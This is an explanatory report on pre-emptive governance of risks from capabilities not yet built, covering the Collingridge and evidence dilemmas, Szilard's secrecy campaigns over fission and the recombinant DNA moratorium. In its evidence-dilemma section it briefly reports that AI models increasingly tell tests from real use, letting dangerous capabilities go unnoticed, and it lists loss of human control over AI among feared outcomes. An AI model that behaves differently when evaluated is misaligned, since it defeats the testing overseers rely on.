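# Acting on risks from capabilities that do not exist yet

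## What does it mean to act before a dangerous capability exists?

In 1935, ten years before atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep certain results in nuclear physics among themselves because he thought the work might lead to a bomb. He did not expect them to agree, because many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

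Szilard's difficulty recurs in the governance of technology. People sometimes foresee that a technology will make serious harm possible before anyone can cause that harm. The case for acting then rests on an argument, which may be wrong. Waiting for proof is also risky, because the proof may be the harm itself, or may come only after too many people have the technology for anyone to take it back. Scientists and governments have faced this choice over nuclear fission, genetic engineering, experiments on dangerous viruses and proposals to cool the planet, and now face it over artificial intelligence (AI).

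In this report, an *early warning* is a public or private claim that a technology will make serious harm possible, made before it does. A *capability* is something that a technology, or the people using it, can do in practice, not just in theory. A *precursor* is an observable result or ability that usually has to come before the dangerous capability. *Lead time* is the time between the first usable warning and the arrival of the capability. *Pre-emptive governance* means the rules, pauses, secrecy or funding limits that people adopt before the feared capability exists or before anyone uses it.

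The word "usable" matters in the definition of lead time. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, 31 years before the first real ones. But his bombs were small devices that burned indefinitely, and physicists had not yet discovered the neutron, so no official could have done much with the book. Szilard's idea, which came to him in September 1933, was much more specific. In *Leo Szilard*, Bernstein (1987) places it five years before the discovery of fission, nine before the first self-sustaining chain reaction and twelve before the bomb.

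A dangerous capability may also have several precursors, none of them decisive. Weart lists the discoveries behind the atomic bomb and finds no single one that showed how to build it, so a physicist who wanted one decisive sign before acting would not have found it. The list begins with artificial radioactivity in 1934 and ends with several unpublished results of 1940. It includes the splitting of uranium in December 1938 and the finding in March 1939 that each split releases two or three neutrons.

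### Three situations

How much a warning can rest on, and what anyone can do about it, depends on how far the technology has come.

Sometimes the science is unknown. When Szilard filed his patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he claimed that if some element gave off more than one neutron when struck by one, a chain reaction of enormous power would follow. He did not know which element would do this or how. The leading British physicists thought his scheme was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

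In other cases the science is known but nobody has built anything. Physicists were in this position in 1939. They could measure neutrons and argue about numbers, and several of the best, including Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr, doubted that a bomb was near. Weart notes that the French physicists who shared this doubt were correct about the bomb people then imagined, a mass of ordinary uranium weighing tons. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough of the rare fissionable form of uranium, and nobody had discovered plutonium. In both 1935 and 1939, experts had sound doubts about the designs then being considered, but those doubts were a poor guide to whether anyone would build a bomb.

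In other cases, the technique exists but the feared product does not. Before the early 1970s, biologists could treat the hazards of mixing genes from different organisms as remote, because joining arbitrary pieces of DNA was extremely hard. *The Biorisk Question*, from the biotechnology company Asimov, describes how a discovery by the biochemist Janet Mertz removed that barrier. Her colleague Paul Berg and others then organised the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, to set rules for the research. In a case like this, the feared product might be one experiment away, which leaves little time to act, but the people who need to agree are few and easy to identify.

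The table places the main cases. Fission appears twice because the state of the science changed between Szilard's warnings.

| Feared capability | Warning | State of the technology then | Capability arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1934 | Science unknown | 1945 |
| Atomic bomb | 1939 | Science known, nothing built | 1945 |
| Lasting loss of human control over AI | 1951 | Science unknown | Not so far |
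| Epidemic from recombinant DNA | 1974 | Technique exists, product does not | Never |
| Blinding lasers as a common weapon of war | By 1995 | Technique exists, product does not | Not so far |
| Laboratory-made influenza that spreads between mammals | 2004 | Technique exists, product does not | 2011 |
| Solar geoengineering on a scale that alters the climate | By 2010 | Science known, nothing built | Not so far |
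| Birth of children with edited genes | 2015 | Technique exists, product does not | 2018 |

The mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the first warnings about AI in 1951, when he suggested that machines might one day take control. Nobody then knew how to build a machine that could. Companies now build new general-purpose AI systems every few months, and people disagree about what those systems can do now and what they will soon be able to do.

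### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A society can avoid a technology's bad effects only if it knows what they are and can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions tend not to hold together. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is plain, change is slow and expensive (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

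The two halves of the dilemma have different causes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, attributes the early ignorance to the fact that a young technology is still changing and its effects show only once firms have turned it into products and sold them at scale. The later loss of control is political. Companies, workers and customers come to depend on the technology and defend it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe scale as a further obstacle he identified. A technology with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure may be cheap to run once built, but it is slow and expensive to correct if the decision to build it proves mistaken. His cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

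Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and choosing those where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo, rather than relying on better forecasts. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. Genus and Stirling complain that many writers cite his dilemma without engaging with the rest of his argument, which is mostly about how to decide while ignorant.

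Some technologies have been controlled successfully, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that none can be. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often cause harm through familiar mechanisms. A new factory process, for example, may emit a gas that chemists have understood for a century, and regulators can act on the gas. Civil aviation is complex and its rare failures are deadly, yet it has become very safe because engineers build in redundant protections and a limited number of competent organisations run the system. The article also counts risks from scientific research itself among the more manageable ones. It identifies two kinds of hardest case: those where the causal mechanism is new, as it was with the chain reaction, and those where a technology consists of diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI closely fits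 the second description.

Two limits matter when the capability does not exist yet. The first is that Collingridge's remedy works only if people can survive and repair their mistakes. Environmental law has often lagged behind pollution and then caught up, but according to the same article, this is a success only where nature can recover from the delay and nothing collapses suddenly or permanently. A first nuclear war would have left little chance to catch up. The second limit is that early control is "easy" only in the sense that few interests stand in the way, and people may still not agree to it. No industry depended on chain reactions in 1935, but Szilard's colleagues still found the idea of scientific secrecy entirely alien.

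### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped produce, describes a newer version of this problem in AI policy, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

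The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the emphasis differs. For Collingridge, delay is harmful because the technology becomes entrenched. In the evidence dilemma, delay is harmful even if control remains possible throughout, because the harm can occur before the studies are done. Bengio and colleagues also warn that early action can entrench ineffective interventions. Rules acquire defenders too, so Collingridge's reasoning is an argument against hasty regulation as well as hasty adoption of technology.

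The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the drawback of early action more mildly, as measures that might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary". It also presented early warning systems, which companies and governments were building, as a possible way to ease the dilemma. Some of these systems trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If evidence is missing, the developer can go ahead under the first design but not under the second. The dilemma soon entered the debate on state policy in the United States when *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted it in its assessment of what is known about AI.

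The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for cyberattacks and for harm from AI-generated media, but the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Testing may not close this gap. The same researchers report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Results on tests before release also predict real-world performance poorly.

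In 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. The companies considered this uncertainty sufficient reason for a fairly modest precaution, but a government would want much stronger evidence before stopping the research altogether.

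### Four tests of success

People often cite an early effort as a success or a failure without saying what it succeeded or failed at. There are four separate things to judge: whether the prediction was right, whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time, whether the action achieved its immediate aim, and whether it changed the outcome.

Recombinant DNA shows why the first two questions need separate answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with AI risk, commissioned the researcher Katja Grace to study historical warnings. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), on the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, Grace concluded that the specific dangers behind the conference proved effectively nonexistent, but that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. A false alarm, meaning a warning about a danger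 that turns out to be nonexistent or far smaller than feared, can still have been a sensible bet, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

A warning that persuades people to act can later look mistaken because the harm it helped prevent never happened. Judging the warning fairly requires asking whether the harm would have been possible if nobody had acted, which depends on knowledge of the technology as well as of what happened.

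An action can also achieve its immediate aim but change very little. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible, and the government created an advisory committee on uranium. Yet according to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Szilard, which also summarises work by Grace, the committee does not appear to have caused the American weapons programme to accelerate later. The fourth question is nearly always the hardest because it requires a comparison with a history in which nobody intervened, so answers to it deserve less confidence than answers to the other three.

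### Why some early efforts looked likely to fail

We need to decide which past cases are comparable before drawing lessons from them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, looked for past efforts that resembled work on AI safety. Its *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) uses six criteria to select them: the threat is novel; credible, highly credentialed scientists are not very concerned; the prediction is complex; the solution is useful for little besides the predicted problem; the effort is a single attempt with little feedback on whether it is working; and action begins fifteen years or more before the expected event. The group's *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) traces these criteria to a 2015 proposal by Alexander Berger.

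Each of these features would count against success. With a novel threat, there is no earlier remedy to adapt. An effort that scientists ignore gets little help or useful criticism from them. A complex prediction can be wrong in more ways, and if it is wrong, a narrow solution is wasted, whereas basic research or general preparedness keeps some value. Without feedback, people may learn of a mistake only when the danger arrives. Acting fifteen years ahead requires forecasting technology and politics that far out.

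The pessimistic argument was also partly statistical. Some people had suggested that AI safety work has all these features and that very few successful efforts share them. That would justify pessimism only if such efforts usually fail, and AI Impacts noted that successes might instead be rare because hardly anyone makes such efforts.

The 2020 survey was inconclusive. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of some 20 leads and scored them out of ten for how closely they matched the criteria, with severity added as a seventh criterion. The number of years in advance and the lack of feedback carried most of the weight. Szilard scored highest at 7.24, just ahead of Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance, while Asilomar scored 5.7. The scores measure foresight under difficult conditions, not success, and AI Impacts calls them highly subjective. The survey also found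 that cases that at first seemed to offer no feedback usually had some. Switzerland, for example, could watch other countries fight while it prepared its mountain defences. Either feedback is more common than people assume, or AI is unusual in lacking it.

The criteria fitted AI better in 2016 than they do in 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so it is hard to claim that there is "little scientific concern". Defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks now have real attacks to learn from. Feedback is still scarcest for a lasting loss of human control, because there has been no complete case to study.

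## Did Szilard's warnings about fission achieve anything?

Szilard's high score in AI Impacts' survey does not show whether he did any good. Between 1934 and 1945 he acted on the danger of atomic weapons at least five times, with different aims and very different results. He took out a secret patent, campaigned twice to keep findings out of the journals, arranged a letter to President Roosevelt, and tried to keep the United States from dropping the bomb on Japan.

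### The patent

In September 1933 Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of atomic power as "moonshine". Rutherford had sound reasons. Two of his colleagues had recently split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) explains that so few of the protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than the hits released. Rutherford had also heard thirty years of speculation about atomic power. The chemist Frederick Soddy had described the earth as a storehouse of explosives in 1903, and nobody had come any closer to setting them off.

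In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he thought of a way round Rutherford's objection while crossing a London street. A chain reaction would supply its own projectiles and need no accelerator. He first suspected that beryllium could sustain one, partly because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He then proposed hiring someone to test all 92 elements in turn, but none of the physicists he approached was enthusiastic. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he might get money for such fantastic ideas in Russia, but not in England.

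Szilard began filing patent applications on the chain reaction in March 1934, and he offered the patent to the British government to keep the idea from being published. The War Office turned it down in October 1935 and the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The patent stayed secret until 1949.

Szilard said he sought a secret patent to keep his idea secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian gave Grace a different interpretation. He thought a secret patent would force military and technical officials to look closely at the idea, and that Szilard hoped they would then pay for research, which they did not. The secrecy protected little, because the patent described no process that would work, and Wellerstein sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought it did.

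The patent did help Szilard, who had spent five years thinking about chain reactions when the news of fission arrived. But even he had nearly stopped, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons split uranium, and in January Szilard hurriedly cancelled his letter.

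### Why the number of neutrons mattered

Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them split another nucleus. Each fission then causes k = ν × p further fissions, and after n generations one fission has become kⁿ. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is 1, as in a reactor, and grows if k is above 1. With k = 2, eighty generations turn one fission into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

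The fraction p is always less than 1, because some neutrons escape through the surface and some nuclei absorb neutrons without splitting. So ν has to be greater than 1, preferably much greater. If each fission releases two neutrons, more than half of them must cause another fission for the reaction to grow. If it releases three and a half, fewer than a third need to. A larger mass loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, which is why there is a critical mass.

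In early 1939, the most informative measurement anyone could make about the prospect of a uranium bomb was of ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission. A value of 1 or less would have shown that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard could have stopped worrying about it, although a high value would not have shown how to build a bomb.

A small experiment was enough to show whether fission releases any neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and set it in a block of beryllium to make a source of slow neutrons. Because the source neutrons were slow, any fast neutrons coming out of the uranium had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939, after one afternoon's work, he and Walter Zinn saw them at Columbia University in New York. Enrico Fermi's team there also found them, using a different apparatus. It was harder to measure how many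 neutrons each fission released. The Columbia physicists estimated about two, which, as Weart notes, made a chain reaction look only barely possible.

### "Nuts!"

The argument over secrecy had started before these experiments. In January Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that they should keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", so he and Szilard went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and could sustain a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and added that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

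Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he himself took it to mean assuming the reaction would work and taking every precaution.

They could have agreed on the ten per cent and still quarrelled. Fermi was applying the ordinary scientific rule that a claim needs good evidence before anyone relies on it, and that rule had served physicists well through decades of failed predictions about atomic energy. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought a weapon so distant that the next generation would build it, if anyone did. Rabi's reply concerned what to do while the evidence was missing, and there the size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. Even so, a ten per cent chance of catastrophe does not show that secrecy would reduce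 it. (The exchange comes from tapes that Szilard made about twenty years later, so the wording may have improved in the telling.)

### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was the most likely to make the same measurements. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he might cable in a few weeks to propose withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that every nuclear laboratory was presumably studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

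Szilard had been about to send the cable. German troops had entered what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later he and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold back the Columbia papers. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the majority's wish, and arranged for the *Physical Review* to delay printing. Then they learned of the French paper. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons was still unpublished, and that Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results too, because the Americans could read them while he could not read theirs.

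While George Pegram, the head of the physics department, considered the matter, Szilard's friends organised. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

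Most of the people asked agreed. Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain, where the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret would be kept, but went along and drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers.

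Joliot refused. His team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had already reported the Carnegie group's work on 24 February. This was a misunderstanding, because the Carnegie physicists had seen only a small number of delayed neutrons from the radioactive fragments, and these neutrons could not sustain a chain reaction. A second release from the agency had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. Szilard explained the difference by return cable, but Joliot answered that he would publish anyway.

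Weart, who used both sides' papers, shows that the mistake was only one of several reasons Joliot refused to join the pact. Joliot believed in open international science. He also expected someone to break the pact. His team would then lose the credit for its discoveries and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power, which he thought was much nearer than weapons. As far as he could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. He also doubted that papers passing between four countries would stay out of Germany, where physicists already understood why fission mattered.

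Pegram then gave up too, partly because of another misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true value is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It persuaded many physicists that the danger was real. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Both governments soon had research programmes, and the paper may also have contributed to Soviet interest.

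MIRI, summarising Grace's 2015 study of Szilard, concludes that the Paris team's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. It certainly determined when they started, but it is harder to say whether withholding it would have delayed them by more than a few months, because German scientists had already discovered fission and published the finding.

### What worked in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals continued to publish fission research. Szilard asked the government committee on uranium to impose secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists something for the papers they gave up, since they still had reputations to make. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer told the scientists that they could censor themselves if they wished.

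By then Szilard had withheld his own paper, completed in February, which showed in detail how a reactor of uranium and carbon might work. He also used it to bargain with the government, which he wanted both to ask him not to publish and to take the research seriously. He would publish unless it did both. Einstein wrote in a March letter, reproduced on Hypertextbook, that the paper would appear in print unless somebody held it up.

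The next secret was how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting the rare form of uranium that undergoes most of the fission. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Heavy water, made with a rare form of hydrogen, works well but was very scarce. Carbon was cheap and would work if it absorbed almost no neutrons, which Fermi and Herbert Anderson confirmed in the spring of 1940. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram had changed his mind since the previous year and asked Fermi not to publish.

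In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that common uranium would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This element was plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic weapon without realising it, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But weeks later two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen any connection with fission, published the first step of the same process in the *Physical Review*. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

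Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had heard about the problem at length from Szilard and Eugene Wigner, found the lasting solution. Breit had just joined a division of the National Research Council, and he had himself put in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. He then asked the journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His reviewers cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest to a few people who needed them. The journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of each author's public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, a year and a half before the country entered the war. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter, they sent their letters to the *Physical Review*, which did not print them until after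 the war, according to Inference.

Breit's plan closely resembled Weisskopf's, including the protection for authors' priority, but circumstances had changed. France was falling to the German army, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Breit also wrote as a member of an established scientific body, and he needed agreement only from editors in one country, whereas Joliot had been asked to trust strangers in four countries.

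### Did secrecy about carbon mislead Germany?

The largest claim for the 1940 effort is that withholding Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in carbon hindered the German reactor programme. Weart, writing in 1976, thought that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists decided in 1941 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, traces that decision to a faulty measurement by Walther Bothe, who found in January 1941 that neutrons diffused about 35 centimetres through graphite, when the correct distance was about 50. The Germans turned to heavy water from Norway, but Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly interrupted the supply, and they never obtained enough.

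In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German reports and the composition of the graphite. They conclude that Bothe was right about his material, which contained too much boron, a strong absorber of neutrons. The table gives some of their absorption figures in millibarns, a unit of area that expresses how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. The corrections are needed because both sides used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons.

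| Graphite | Absorption, wartime figure | Absorption, corrected | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens (Germany) | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX (ordinary American) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer (Pennsylvania coke) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT (first reactor) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Pure carbon has an absorption cross-section of about 3.2 millibarns on the same scale. A 1940 German calculation put the upper limit for useful neutron multiplication at 7.8 millibarns, so even the corrected Siemens figure left almost no margin.

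Publishing the secret number would also have given the Germans only experimental support for a value that their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, had already guessed in 1939 and assumed from the start. Both he and Fermi and Anderson had arrived at 3.0 millibarns, the latter almost certainly through an error in their method. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

Publishing Fermi's measurement might have made Bothe suspect his graphite sooner. But his colleague Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months anyway, and when the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the impurities but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had ended in January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement, and the steel industry needed all the coke it could get. The Americans almost gave up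 on graphite too. In early 1941 Szilard thought heavy water or beryllium more promising. The Americans succeeded with graphite because they had an unusually pure coke from one Pennsylvania oil company and could take over a manufacturer's production.

Park and colleagues make a strong case that materials and money decided the outcome, and secrecy about carbon probably did little to hinder Germany. It may have had more effect on the British and the Soviets, who also neglected carbon at first, but Szilard was not trying to stop them.

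### Einstein's letter and the American bomb

In July 1939 Szilard worked out that uranium and graphite might sustain a chain reaction, and began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He and Wigner drove to Long Island to ask Einstein to warn the Belgians. The plan changed when Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, offered to take a letter to Roosevelt in person. Einstein signed the letter on 2 August, and Sachs delivered it in October.

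Roosevelt appointed an advisory committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on 21 October 1939, the army's representative said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner replied that if so, the army's budget could perhaps be cut. The army's representative promised the physicists $2,000 for graphite. The sum grew to $6,000 and reached Columbia the following spring. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

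Wellerstein told Grace that without the letter some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. He places the turning point in 1941, when British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. Briggs did not pass on their report. A British emissary came to find out what had happened to it and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research. Bush took control of the work, and by late 1942 he had secured a full production programme. He expected it to cost $400 million, but it cost $2 billion.

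Szilard's warnings helped to start the American project, though less directly than is often told. They brought in the first money for graphite, and he and Fermi later built the first reactor. But the British research that persuaded Bush began after the French paper of April 1939, which Szilard had tried to keep from being published, so that paper probably did more for the American bomb than the letter he arranged. Fear of a German bomb also helped to produce the American one, but the German army handed its programme to a civilian ministry in 1942 because it had concluded that the work would not decide the war, and Germany never had a bomb to deter.

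### The failure of international control

By 1944 some of the scientists were also worried about a nuclear arms race after the war. Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing the technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill was angry. In September both signed a note rejecting the idea, as Byers (2002) recounts in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*.

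Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945, warning that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by sea and truck. Einstein again wrote to introduce him. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable.

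In June a University of Chicago committee, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the secretary of war what became known as the Franck Report. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an agreement to control the weapons, and that the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. Arthur Compton, who directed their laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering note that played it down. Within days a panel consisting of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In their letter, available from Famous Trials as *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*, they did recommend telling Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand.

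This was an unusually pure case of Collingridge's entrenchment. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had discussed with a senior official what would happen if anyone balked at using the bomb. He thought it would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. Byers doubts that the Franck group expected to change the decision. International control kept wide support for a while after the war, even among military men, and in September 1945 Bush pressed President Truman to pursue it. The idea was abandoned as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

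### How the case scores

The four tests of success give different answers for each effort.

| Effort | Was the prediction right? | Was it reasonable then? | Did it meet its immediate aim? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, 1934–36 | Right about chain reactions, wrong about the mechanism | Barely | Secrecy yes, funding no | No, beyond preparing Szilard |
| Secrecy, early 1939 | Right about the bomb, wrong about Germany's progress | Yes | No | Very little |
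| Einstein's letter, 1939 | As above | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Secrecy, 1940 | As above | Yes | Yes | Perhaps a little |
| Proposals for control, 1944–45 | Yes, an arms race followed | Yes | No | No |

The 1940 entry is the most open to dispute. MIRI reports Grace's conclusion that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone, although Germany fell behind for other reasons. Expected effect seems a fair standard for judging the decision. Breit could not know in June 1940 that the German army would lose interest, and delaying a few papers was a small sacrifice for some protection in case it did not.

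Wellerstein considers the self-censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution because of its effect on American institutions. It got physicists used to security review, which was handled first by the journals, then by civilian officials, and by 1943 by the army. The people who set it up expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but it became permanent.

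## Was the pause on recombinant DNA a success if the danger was not real?

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists around the world to put off certain genetic engineering experiments. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he then looked for precedents, read Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the treaty banning weapons of mass destruction in outer space, and found nothing that told him how to proceed.

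Szilard had tried to keep results from an enemy, while Berg and his colleagues published their fears in three leading journals. Everyone they asked to stop did so. But the germs they worried about never appeared, whereas the bomb Szilard foresaw was built.

### The fear

Researchers make recombinant DNA by using an enzyme to cut out a piece of one organism's DNA, then joining that piece to a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. They put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece every time it divides.

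Talbot (1983) explained in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign piece usually amounts to one gene or less, in a bacterium that already has thousands. But one gene might matter a great deal if it came from a tumour virus. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was planning to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 was known to cause tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991) reported in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that it had also contaminated some early polio vaccine, and that many people who received the vaccine had antibodies to the virus.

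Mertz described her plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that the altered bacteria might settle in people's guts and spread cancer genes through the population, and he later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg was indignant, but he consulted other scientists and gave up the plan to put SV40 into *E. coli*.

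Biologists had good reason to doubt that such bacteria would stay in the laboratory. Many people entering the field had trained in chemistry or physics and knew little about handling germs. Fredrickson describes them working with viruses on open benches and sucking cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug between the culture and their lips.

There were also reasons to think that an escape would do no harm. Scientists knew from experience that mutant organisms tend to be weak, and the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against recombinant organisms. Another reason emerged only later, when biologists learned that DNA often moves between species in nature.

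### The moratorium

Berg's laboratory joined SV40 to bacterial DNA in a test tube in 1972, but the method was so laborious that few others could use it. The next year Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, found a way to do such work with a single enzyme. Berg said that this "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began telephoning him for materials for alarming experiments without having thought about the hazards.

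Boyer described the method at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published their letter in *Science* that September. The academy appointed a committee under Berg.

In July 1974 the committee called for a pause. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked scientists to think carefully before inserting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. An international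 meeting early the next year would review the hazards and the pause. The committee acknowledged that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might end some worthwhile research.

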